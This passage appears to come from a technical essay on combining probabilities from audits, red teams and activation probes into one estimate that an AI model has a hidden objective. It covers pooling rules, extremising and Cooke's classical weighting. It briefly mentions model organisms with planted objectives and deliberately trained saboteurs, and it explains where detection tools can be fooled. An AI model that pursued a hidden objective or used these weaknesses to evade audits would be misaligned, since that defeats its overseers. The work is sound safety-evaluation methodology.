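The multiplicative pool measures how far each source has moved from a shared prior and multiplies the movements together:

pooled odds = prior odds × (odds₁/prior odds) × … × (oddsₙ/prior odds)

In the example, each bracket is the likelihood ratio of one verdict. The pooled odds are 1/19 × 0.42 × 0.56 × 4 × 4, or 0.197, which is a probability of 16.5%.

This applies Bayes' rule four times, assuming that the sources are conditionally independent, which means that among models with a hidden objective, one source's verdict gives no information about another's, and likewise among models without one. Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 200,000 models, 10,000 have a hidden objective. The pattern of two clean results and two flags appears in 40% × 50% × 80% × 40% of them, or 640 models, and in 95% × 90% × 20% × 10% of the 190,000 others, or 3,249 models. So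 640 of the 3,889 models with this pattern have a hidden objective, which is 16.5%. If the sources tend to make the same mistakes, the true share will be different.

Genest and Schervish derived a product formula for experts who are conditionally independent in this sense. *Combining Expert Judgments* had already proved that a decision maker with a single calibrated expert should multiply the expert's probability by his own prior and renormalise. It also obtained a simple multiplicative rule for several experts. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that such a rule does not let the decision maker express how the expert's assessment depends on the decision maker's own. It argues that anyone who calibrates an expert properly has to work out that dependence anyway.

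Dividing by the prior odds is essential. If the developer only multiplied the four sources' odds together, the initial 5% would count four times, and the answer would be about 1 in 35,000.

The pools respond differently to a useless test. Suppose the developer adds a fifth tool that flags sound and flawed models equally often. Its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1, so on its own it leaves the probability at 5%. Adding it lowers the equal-weight linear pool from 9.9% to 9.0% and the logarithmic pool from 6.8% to 6.4%, while the multiplicative pool stays at 16.5%. A developer who averages could therefore make a worrying result look better by running more useless tests.

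### What each pool preserves

Mathematicians usually compare pools by listing properties that a good pool should have, called axioms, and working out which formulas have them. In the table, P₁ to Pₙ are the sources' probabilities over a set of possible states, F is the pooling formula, and P is its result. A and B are events, such as "the model has a hidden objective". A superscript L marks probabilities updated on evidence L. The table's verdicts don't cover the trivial pool that gives one source all the weight.

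| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | If all sources give the same probabilities, the pool gives them too | if P₁ = … = Pₙ, then P = P₁ | yes | yes | no |
| Zero preservation | If all sources give an event zero, the pool gives it zero | if P₁(A) = … = Pₙ(A) = 0, then P(A) = 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Event-by-event pooling | The pooled probability of an event depends only on the sources' probabilities of that event | P(A) = D(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)), where D may differ between events | yes | only with two states | only with two states |
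| External Bayesianity | When all sources receive the same evidence, it makes no difference whether the update comes before or after pooling | F(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ | no | yes | no |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | When one source receives evidence, it makes no difference whether that source updates before pooling or the group updates after | F(P₁, …, Pᵢᴸ, …, Pₙ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ | no | no | yes |
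| Independence preservation | If all sources treat two events as independent, so does the pool | if Pᵢ(A and B) = Pᵢ(A) × Pᵢ(B) for every i, then P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) | no | no | no |

Dietrich and List show that whether a pool should respect unanimity, by returning the probability that every source agrees on, depends on where the opinions came from. Suppose four experts start at 5%, read the same transcript, and each arrive at 20%. The group has no reason to go above 20%. Now suppose that four tools with independent errors each raise the probability from 5% to 20%. Each has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by all four ratios gives odds of about 27 to 1, or 96%. The multiplicative pool gives 96% in both cases, which is right for the tools but far too high for the experts.

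*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) discusses a case in which a doctor is 97% sure of a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of it. Many people feel that the doctor should become more confident, but any average of the two figures would make her slightly less confident. They are right to the extent that the colleague reached the answer independently.

Zero preservation is uncontroversial, but the logarithmic and multiplicative pools go much further. If one source with positive weight gives a state a probability of zero, the product for that state is zero whatever the others report. If one source gives a state zero and another gives it 100%, every state's product is zero and the formula is undefined. Dietrich and List therefore define both pools only for sources that give every state a probability above zero. A developer should not treat an observed false-alarm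 rate of zero as the true rate, because one flag from that tool would override every other source.

The linear pool violates the independence axiom even in simple cases. Suppose a model might have either of two flaws. One source gives each flaw a 10% chance and treats them as independent, so it gives both together 1%. Another also treats them as independent but gives each 50%, so it gives both together 25%. The average gives each flaw 30% and both together 13%, though independence would require 9%. The logarithmic pool gives each flaw 25% and both together 6.25%, which preserves independence here. But Genest and Wagner proved in 1987 that, with five or more states, only pools that adopt a single expert's opinion always preserve independence within a large class of reasonable-looking pools.

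Opinions differ on whether this loss of independence matters. Elkin and Pettigrew report an argument that a group whose pool creates such correlations will accept a set of bets certain to lose money. Dietrich and List reply that a group need only preserve independence that reflects the causes at work, not accidental independence. An assessor can apply this distinction by deciding which claims are causally separate before pooling.

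### Why the case for averaging needs three states

In the best-known theorem on pooling, Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that when there are more than two possible states, only linear pools satisfy both unanimity and event-by-event pooling, as Dietrich and List explain. McConway also showed that event-by-event pooling is equivalent to what statisticians call marginalisation, which means that a group gets the same answer whether it discards unwanted detail before or after pooling.

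Event-by-event pooling is attractive in practice because a panel can split a large question into small ones and settle them separately. It also prevents anyone from changing the panel's answer to one question by adding another to the list.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose the possible states are that the model has no hidden objective, a harmless one or a dangerous one. The pooled probability of "harmless or dangerous" has to equal the pooled probability of "harmless" plus that of "dangerous". If the pool works event by event with a formula D, then D must satisfy

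D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y)

for every pair of lists of probabilities x and y that could arise. Only a weighted sum does this, and unanimity then forces the weights to add up to 1. In a tutorial on pooling, Wagner puts the same fact another way: weighted averages are the only pooling functions whose results add up to 1 without rescaling.

A yes-or-no claim has two states, so D only has to satisfy D(x) + D(1 − x) = 1. The logarithmic pool satisfies this, as do many other formulas. The theorem therefore doesn't support averaging when the only question is whether a model is safe. Elkin and Pettigrew's survey states the theorem without the three-state condition, which makes the case for averaging yes-or-no claims look stronger than it is.

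The condition matters when the developer divides the claim more finely. Suppose two sources both give a hidden objective a 10% chance. One divides this into 9% for a harmless objective and 1% for a dangerous one, and the other does the reverse. With two states, hidden objective or none, the logarithmic pool gives a hidden objective 10%. With three states, the geometric means are 90% for no hidden objective, 3% for a harmless one and 3% for a dangerous one. These add up to 96%, so the pooled probability of a hidden objective is 6/96, or 6.25%, below the 10% that both sources gave. Anyone who uses a logarithmic pool should fix the list of states before seeing the results, because a finer list can lower the probability of a problem on which the sources agree.

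Sources that report only "yes" or "no" are harder to combine. Dietrich and List note that the analogous axioms for yes-or-no judgments on connected claims typically allow only a dictatorship, in which the group always adopts one member's view. This is a good reason to convert verdicts into probabilities before combining them.

### Evidence that reaches every source

Suppose two sources put the probability of a hidden objective at 10% and 50%. A new test result then arrives with a likelihood ratio of 4, which everyone accepts.

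| Pool, with equal weights | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30%, then 63% | 31% and 80%, then 55% |
| Logarithmic | 25%, then 57% | 31% and 80%, then 57% |

The linear pool gives 63% or 55% on the same evidence, depending on whether the test result reaches the panel before or after its members submit their probabilities. If company policy stopped a release at 60%, this timing would decide the outcome. Dietrich and List make the general point that a pool violating external Bayesianity lets someone steer the group by choosing when to disclose information. The logarithmic pool avoids this because its weights add up to 1, so if all the odds rise by a factor of 4, their weighted geometric mean does too.

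The multiplicative pool fails in the opposite way, by counting the common evidence once for every source. Suppose the two sources above started from a shared prior of 10%. Their multiplicative pool is then 50%, and updating it on the new result gives 80%. But if each source updates before pooling and the developer still measures their changes from 10%, the pool is 94%. The developer can count the common result only once by including it in the shared prior.

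Elkin and Pettigrew list multiplicative pools as satisfying external Bayesianity because they define the axiom only for evidence that rules some states out with certainty. The likelihood of such evidence is 1 in some states and 0 in the others, and neither number changes when multiplied by itself. Verdicts from fallible tools do not rule states out with certainty.

They also dispute that external Bayesianity is always desirable. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a certain horse won the day before. One thinks it very likely and the other very unlikely. If the group learns that the horse did win, it should perhaps give more weight to the one who expected it. A theorem they credit to Raiffa shows that the linear pool gives the same result before or after updating if the weights change in proportion to the probability each source gave to the evidence. In the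 numerical example, equal weights would become 34% for the lower source and 66% for the higher one, and pooling before or after updating would then give 63%.

This defence works if the weights express a belief about which source is right, as in the first interpretation of the linear pool. It is weaker when the weights are based on a long record of measured accuracy, because one correct prediction should hardly change that record.

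Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian formula. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) described all the formulas with this property in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* and gave conditions under which the result is a geometric average. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions technical and not compelling in themselves. Some of the other externally Bayesian formulas let the weights depend on the opinions.

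For a yes-or-no claim, such as whether a model is safe, external Bayesianity and unanimity preservation rule out the average but do not single out the logarithmic pool. Taking the highest probability that any source gives also satisfies both axioms. It preserves unanimity, and it is externally Bayesian because multiplying all the odds by 4 also multiplies the highest odds by 4. The median of an odd number of sources satisfies both axioms for the same reasons.

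Together, the theorems show that with three or more states, no formula that combines several sources can satisfy unanimity, event-by-event pooling and external Bayesianity. The first two axioms allow only linear pools, and a linear pool satisfies the third only if it follows a single source. An assessor who wants to combine sources therefore has to choose which axiom to give up.

Supra-Bayesian pooling, as Dietrich and List call it, instead treats everyone's reported probability as data and applies Bayes' rule to the whole set. It requires a probability for every possible combination of reports in each state of the world, and they doubt that a group could find or agree on such a model. It also seldom produces a geometric average, because the conditions for doing so are restrictive, according to Baccelli and Stewart's *Support for Geometric Pooling*.

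### Why an average of calibrated sources is underconfident

Suppose half of 1,000 models are flawed, and two tests that err independently each flag 80% of the flawed models and 20% of the sound ones. Based on either test alone, a flagged model has an 80% chance of being flawed, and an unflagged model has a 20% chance. An assessor who reports those probabilities is calibrated.

| Result | Flawed models | Sound models | Average of the two probabilities | Actual share flawed |
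|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 320 | 20 | 80% | 94% |
| One flags | 160 | 160 | 50% | 50% |
| Neither flags | 20 | 320 | 20% | 6% |

When the two tests agree, the average is too close to 50%, whether the probability is high or low, because it doesn't count the second result as additional evidence. The logarithmic pool gives the same 80%, 50% and 20% here, so it has the same problem.

The problem does not depend on independent errors. Let Y be 1 for a flawed model and 0 for a sound one, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities from two calibrated sources, and let m be their average. Variance (var) measures how widely a quantity spreads, and covariance (cov) measures how far two quantities move together. Calibration implies that the covariance of Y with each source's probability equals that probability's own variance. It follows that

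cov(Y, m) = ½ var(p₁) + ½ var(p₂)

var(m) = ½ var(p₁) + ½ var(p₂) − ¼ var(p₁ − p₂)

The second quantity is smaller than the first whenever the sources sometimes disagree; the two would be equal if the average were calibrated too. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of points the share of flawed models rises, on average, for each point that m rises. In the table this ratio is 0.09/0.0612, or 1.47. When the average is 30 points above the base rate of 50%, the share of flawed models is 44 points above it.

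Ranjan and Gneiting established a more general form of the result. *Aggregating predictions from experts*, a review of the field by McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), describes Ranjan and Gneiting's finding that, for forecasts of a quantity, a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is necessarily too spread out and therefore miscalibrated. The review lists several repairs, including the spread-adjusted linear pool, which transforms each forecast before averaging, and the beta-transformed linear pool, which transforms the average.

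In the running example, an underconfident probability is one that is too close to the initial 5%, not to 50%. If the probe and the readout both flag a model and err independently, the average is 17.4% but the true probability is 46%. If the audit and the red team both find nothing, the average is 2.5% and the true probability is 1.2%.

All this assumes that the sources are calibrated to begin with. If they are overconfident, averaging may happen to correct some of the error.

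### Extremising

Extremising is the simplest repair for an underconfident pool. It raises the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^a

In the table of two tests, raising the odds to a power of 2 turns 4 into 16, so 80% becomes 94%. It also turns 20% into 6% and leaves 50% unchanged. All three results match the actual shares.

In practice, forecasters estimate the correction from past questions. *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) used probabilities from 2,365 volunteers for 166 yes-or-no questions about international events, such as whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify an expanded bailout fund by November 2011. The average question had 784 forecasters. The model assumes that people with the same self-rated expertise report log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that are on average a fixed multiple of the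 ideal log-odds. A multiple below 1 means the group is underconfident, and dividing by it extremises their forecasts. The researchers chose the overall scale that gave the best accuracy score across many questions with known outcomes.

Satopää later wrote that forecast aggregation has historically been largely empirical, and argued that an empirical method without theory lacks credibility. This is a serious problem for AI safety, where assessors have few resolved cases to learn from. For example, the blind audit of Anthropic's deliberately trained saboteurs involved five models. An exponent that worked for 166 political questions may not work for questions about hidden objectives.

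The standard formula also pushes probabilities away from 50%, which is the wrong starting point for a rare flaw. The developer's logarithmic pool is 6.8%, slightly above the prior of 5%, so on balance the evidence suggests a hidden objective. Squaring the odds would reduce the probability to 0.5%, as if the evidence pointed the other way. The developer should instead extremise away from the prior:

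extremised odds = prior odds × (pooled odds/prior odds)^a

A power of 1 leaves the logarithmic pool at 6.8%. Powers of 2, 3 and 4 raise it to 9.2%, 12.4% and 16.5%, and the last of these is the multiplicative pool. So with equal weights and n sources, the multiplicative pool is a logarithmic pool extremised by a power of n. Intermediate powers suit sources whose evidence partly overlaps, but choosing one requires measuring how correlated the sources' errors are.

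Extremising is most dangerous when the sources share their evidence or their mistakes. A power of 4 would turn the 20% estimate from the four experts who read one transcript into 96%, and if they had all misread the transcript, it would magnify the error. Extremising is also dangerous when it makes a system look safer. Squaring the odds turns a probability of 1% into about 0.01%, so the developer would claim a risk a hundred times lower without running another test.

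### Tools with different evidence and experts with the same evidence

According to Dietrich and List, the choice of formula should depend on who holds which information. When all sources have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, unanimity and external Bayesianity are both reasonable, which favours the logarithmic pool. When each source also has private information, neither axiom is reasonable any longer. Dietrich and List replace them with individualwise Bayesianity and prove that only multiplicative pools satisfy it.

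Results from separate tools are closer to private information. A new probe result with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise the odds of a hidden objective by a factor of 4. In a logarithmic pool of four equally weighted sources, it raises them by a factor of only 1.41, because the pool treats the result as one opinion among four. For the invented developer, whose sources have known error rates and a common starting point, the multiplicative figure of 16.5% is right if the sources err independently.

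A review panel usually needs the logarithmic pool. Suppose three reviewers examine the same flag from the probe and estimate its likelihood ratio as 2, 4 and 8. They disagree about one piece of evidence, so the group should use the geometric mean of the ratios, 4, which raises the probability from 5% to 17.4%. Multiplying the ratios would give 64 and raise the probability to 77%, because it would count the one flag as three separate flags.

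Most safety reviews involve both situations, and the developer can pool in two stages. The developer first takes the geometric mean of the reviewers' likelihood ratios for each tool's verdict, then multiplies the results for the different tools. This works only if the reviewers give a separate likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. A reviewer who reports an overall probability of 15% may already have taken the probe's flag into account, and multiplying by the probe's ratio would then count the flag twice.

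Sources that start from different priors need a similar correction. Dietrich and List suggest pooling the priors with a geometric mean, since they rest on shared background information, and measuring how far each source moved from its own prior. Suppose the probe team starts at 2% and the readout team at 10%, or odds of 1/49 and 1/9. The geometric mean of these odds is 1/21, a probability of 4.5%. If each team then sees a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4, the pooled odds are 16/21, a probability of 43%. The developer needs each team's prior to do this calculation, so the teams should record their priors before testing starts.

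Neither formula is right when only some of the sources share a piece of evidence. Dietrich and List describe a more complicated recursive pool for that case. They also warn that individualwise Bayesianity fails when private evidence is correlated, because the combined strength of two correlated results is not the product of their likelihood ratios. Results from two tools that read the same activations are one example.

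## Weighting sources by their past accuracy

The linear and logarithmic pools need a weight for each source, and so far the developer has given all four sources equal weight. Unequal weights make sense if some sources have a better record than others. The most thoroughly tested way to set them is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Governments and companies have used it to pool experts' judgments on nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease. The model has been tested on people estimating quantities, so an AI developer can use only part of it to weight testing tools.

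### How the classical model works

Each expert first answers seed questions, which come from the expert's own field and have answers that the organisers know, or will soon know, but the expert does not. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes an investment firm that wanted to forecast the rents of its own properties. The seed questions were about published office-rent indices for large Dutch cities. General-knowledge questions cannot replace seed questions, because people's scores on them do not predict how well they judge questions in their own field.

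For each question, the expert states three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, then over many questions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall in these intervals, from lowest to highest.

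The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit those percentages. If N is the number of seeds and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true values in the four intervals, the organisers calculate

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty interval adds nothing. T is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for tests of this kind. The calibration score is the p-value, which is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck.

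Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions.

| | Below the 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% quantile | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if calibrated | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| First expert | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Second expert | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.62 | 0.014 |

For the first expert, T is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.5 ln 1.111), or 1.50. For the second, it is 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 4), or 10.62. Half the true values fell outside the second expert's 90% intervals, and a calibrated expert would get a T at least this high only about 1.4% of the time.

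A score of 0.68 does not mean a 68% chance that the first expert is calibrated. The score is also coarse when there are few seeds. Nobody can score above 0.83 on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half a true value to fall in some intervals. If one of the first expert's true values had fallen below the 5% quantile instead of slightly above it, the score would have been 0.24 instead of 0.68.

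An expert could be calibrated but useless by always giving very wide intervals, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the organisers take the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and usually extend it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of this range that an expert's four intervals take up, and p₁ to p₄ are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, the score for that question is

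p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

and the organisers average it over the seeds. Suppose other members of the panel gave such varied answers that the first expert's 5% to 95% interval always takes up only the middle half of the range, and the second expert's takes up the middle tenth, each with the median in the centre. Their information scores are then 0.37 and 1.76.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. The products for these two experts are 0.25 and 0.025, so the first gets 91% of their combined weight and the second gets 9%. Calibration usually determines which expert gets more weight, because it varies far more than information does. Here the second expert's information score is almost five times the first's, but the first expert's calibration score is 49 times the second's.

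The organisers also give no weight to any expert whose calibration score is below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, they try different values, score each resulting pool on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keep the value that gives the pool the highest product. A cutoff between 0.014 and 0.68 would give the first expert all the weight. The rule is designed so that, over many questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they really believe. Cooke and Goossens also searched directly for the weights that gave the pool the best score, but those weights often had little to do with how well each expert had done.

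Finally, the organisers take a weighted average, called a linear pool, of the experts' distributions for the questions they want answered. Suppose the first expert gives a 10% chance that some quantity will exceed a danger level, and the second gives 60%. The pool gives 14% with the weights above, 10% if the cutoff excludes the second expert, and 35% with equal weights.

### Performance weights against equal weights

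Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights on 45 panels with 521 experts. Performance weights gave a higher product of calibration and information in 44 panels. This is weak evidence about new questions, because the comparison used the same seed questions that had set the weights. A cutoff chosen to maximise a score on ten questions will usually do well on those ten. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that no theorem guarantees an advantage over equal weights. In 15 panels, one expert received all the weight.

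Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights. Organisers rarely learn the true answers to a panel's real questions in time, so he used the seed questions, whose answers were already known. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and scored the panel's combined answer to the one he had removed. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, there would be a 21% chance of performance weights doing at least that well.

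*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) checked and confirmed half of Clemen's numbers, but suggested that the procedure works against performance weights. Removing a seed raises the weight of experts who answered it badly, and the pool then has to predict that seed. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have predicted the tosses equally well, so they get equal weight and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The tester then scores the pool on the removed tail, to which it now gives only a 32% chance.

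To avoid this bias, Cooke's 2008 reply split the seeds in half in each of 13 studies with at least 16 seeds, then used each half to set weights for predicting the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, which Cooke calculated would happen only 0.12% of the time by chance. But the two halves of a study are not independent, because they share the same experts. Performance weights won both halves in nine studies, lost both in two and won one half in the other two. If we exclude the two tied studies, a record of nine to two or better has about a 3% chance if the methods are equally good, which still favours performance weights, but much less strongly.

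Later tests used more studies. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible division of the seeds in 62 studies, and Cooke reports that performance weights did better in 45. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used only divisions that set the weights from 80% of the seeds, because weights based on fewer seeds fluctuate too much. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies done between 2006 and 2015. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) added 16 studies, and performance weights did better in 42 of the 49. If none of the earlier results changed, those 42 include all 16 added studies.

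However, equal weights were slightly better calibrated on the held-out seeds, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights scored better overall because their distributions were more concentrated. In the 33 earlier studies, their information score was about twice that of equal weights. Colson and Cooke consider a calibration gap of this size small, because scores within a single panel often differ by a factor of 10,000. But a test on two or three held-out questions can barely detect poor calibration. A decision maker who mainly fears a confident wrong answer has less reason to prefer performance weights than the count of 42 out of 49 suggests.

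Performance weighting has some support from a measure that does not reward narrow distributions. Colson and Cooke report that, in the tests by Eggstaff and colleagues, the median of the performance-weighted pool was closer to the true value in 74% of predictions.

Groups can also discuss the question instead of using weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) tested both kinds of weight against the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which experts discuss their evidence and agree on what an impartial observer would believe. For a planned trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease, all three methods did better than the individual experts, and the discussion did best. The study used only one panel, so the result may not hold for others.

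### Whether ten seeds are enough

Most of these studies had between 8 and 16 seed questions. Williams and colleagues report Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Weighting experts equally avoids the error that comes from judging their calibration on too few questions.

In a 2013 paper, Cooke had already calculated how well a few seeds can distinguish a calibrated expert from a severely overconfident one, whose 90% intervals contain only 60% of true values. The overconfident expert gets the better calibration score 24% of the time with five seeds and 14% of the time with ten. Even 50 seeds cannot reliably separate a calibrated expert from a mildly overconfident one, whose 90% intervals contain 80% of true values. Cooke concludes that the studies are designed to detect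 large differences. Bolger and Rowe are therefore right about small differences, but the method can still be useful if experts often differ greatly.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts really differ in accuracy or only by luck. For each of 49 panels, they randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times. If experts differ only by luck, the real panel should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. Luck alone would produce this in two or three panels. The researchers estimate that experts differ only by luck in about ten of the 49 panels.

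Even when experts really differ, the weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible groups of 13 seeds. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. They conclude that such tests support the method in general but not the particular weights in any one study. Colson and Cooke describe a study of surgical procedures in which performance weights did better than equal weights on the full set of seeds, but equal weights did better on held-out seeds, regardless of how many seeds were used to set the performance weights.

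### Seed questions that share a cause

The chi-square calculation assumes that the seeds are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows how dependence between seeds can distort the result. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were counts of terrorist attacks in 2016, each for a different region. If violence had unexpectedly surged everywhere that year, all eight true values could have landed above an expert's upper quantiles, and this one surprise would have made a calibrated expert look badly overconfident.

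The usual calculation should give 5% of calibrated experts a score below 0.05. In Calleo's simulations with strongly related seeds, it gave 25% of them such a score with 20 seeds and 68% with 100. Adding related seeds made the problem worse because the calculation treats each one as independent evidence. If every pair of seeds has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them carries less information than 16 independent seeds.

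Calleo's simplest correction divides N by the design effect to get the effective number of seeds. With a design effect of 1.5, the ten seeds in the example above count as 6.7. The first expert's calibration score rises from 0.68 to 0.80 and the second's from 0.014 to 0.07, so the ratio between them falls from 49 to 12. In three real studies with 18 to 21 seeds each, Calleo estimated that the seeds were equivalent to 11 to 13 independent ones. The estimates ranged from about 8 to 15 under other assumptions about which seeds were related.

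The correction made the scores more accurate but did not improve the pooled forecasts. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, some of them biased or overconfident. It set their weights using 20 seed questions and scored the pools on 40 new ones. Weights with no cutoff clearly beat equal weights, with errors 13% to 19% smaller. With the optimised cutoff, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and errors ranged from 6% smaller to 1% larger than with equal weights. Correcting for dependence left these results about the same or slightly worse, because the uncorrected score mostly penalised experts who really were worse.

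This is good evidence against the optimised cutoff, though the size of the gain from dropping it depends on how much the simulated experts differed. Some practitioners had already stopped optimising. Cooke mentioned in his 2008 reply that Willy Aspinall, who has run many panels on volcanoes, prefers a cutoff low enough to give every expert some weight. Cooke thought this did not really fit the theory but said it had worked well in practice.

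Calleo also points out a weakness in the tests on held-out seeds. If a tester divides related seeds at random, the same surprise affects both the seeds that set the weights and those that test them, so an expert who happened to anticipate it will do well on both. Keeping related seeds on the same side of the division would make the test fairer, but the divisions that produced the 42 wins out of 49 did not do this.

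### Scoring tools on model organisms

A seed question for an AI testing tool could be whether a certain model has a hidden objective. The answer is yes for model organisms with a planted objective and no for clean controls. Yes-or-no answers have no quantiles, so the developer needs another way to score them.

A suitable choice is a proper scoring rule, which gives a source its best expected score when it reports the probability it really holds. The Brier score is a common one. If a source gives probability p, and y is 1 for a flawed model and 0 for a sound one, the score is (p − y)², and lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

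q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest when p equals q.

Cooke objects to adding up such scores to set weights, using the example of two weather forecasters. Each gives a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using each of ten values from 5% to 95% on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly calibrated but get a better Brier score (0.08 against 0.17, where lower is better), because they separate wet days from dry ones perfectly.

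The objection matters if the stated probabilities are pooled directly, as in the classical model, but it matters less if the developer can translate a tool's output first. Given enough seeds, the developer could learn that every output above 50% from the second forecaster means rain, and would then have a perfect forecast. For tools, separating flawed models from sound ones is harder than translating the output, and the Brier score rewards that separation.

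Suppose the developer in the invented example scores the four sources on seeds, converting each source's flag or clean result into the share of seeds with that result that are flawed. A useful source has a lower Brier score than a constant forecast equal to the overall share of flawed seeds. The developer makes each source's weight proportional to this improvement.

| Source | Weight if half the seeds are flawed | Weight if 5% of the seeds are flawed |
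|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | 34% | 49% |
| Red team | 19% | 17% |
| Activation probe | 35% | 23% |
| Activation readout | 12% | 10% |

The linear pool gives a 9.5% probability of a hidden objective with the first set of weights, 7.4% with the second and 9.9% with equal weights. The hit rates and false-alarm rates are the same in every case. The audit gains weight when few seeds are flawed because it raises the fewest false alarms. A test set with equal numbers of model organisms and controls would therefore give the wrong weights for judging a rare flaw, unless the developer adjusted the scores to the expected 5% flaw rate.

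The developer doesn't need these weights if it knows each source's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratios already reflect each source's accuracy, so adding a performance weight would discount a weak source twice. For a tool with simple verdicts, the best use of seeds is therefore to measure these two rates. Performance weights are more useful for sources that report a probability with no known likelihood ratio, such as a human reviewer or an AI judge that has read all the transcripts.

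### Why a good score on seeds may not carry over

Model organisms are expensive to make, and a few of them can't reliably rank tools of similar quality. Suppose one tool judges 80% of models correctly and another judges 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. On ten models, the worse tool gets more right answers 22% of the time and ties 18% of the time. On 100 models, it still gets more right answers about 4% of the time.

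Many collections also contain fewer independent seeds than models. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 hidden behaviours, and a tester misled by one version of a behaviour can be misled by the other three, just as one mistake can affect estimates of eight regional counts of terrorist attacks. If a tool's results on the four versions have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 56 models are equivalent to about 22 independent ones for estimating the tool's average hit rate.

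More seeds don't help if they differ from the target in a way that matters, which can happen with human experts too. Barons and Aspinall (2019), in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, asked ten specialists how food prices would change if Britain left the European Union with or without a trade deal. The seeds were past changes in food prices, which are as close to the target as anyone could expect. But an expert who is good at judging ordinary price changes might still misjudge the effect of leaving without a deal, which had no precedent.

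The difference is probably greater for tools that read activations. A tool could get a high weight for detecting the traces that narrow training leaves in model organisms, and then miss a real hidden objective. An optimised cutoff would make the mistake worse by giving that tool nearly all the weight.

Tool builders can also tune a tool on the seeds, whereas experts in the classical model do not know the answers when they respond. For example, a team building a probe can run it many times on a public set of model organisms and keep the version that scores best. To prevent this, a separate team should make the final seeds, using behaviours and training recipes that the builders have not seen. Holding back some versions of a familiar behaviour is not enough, for the same reason that Calleo recommends keeping related seeds together.

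### When equal weights are safer

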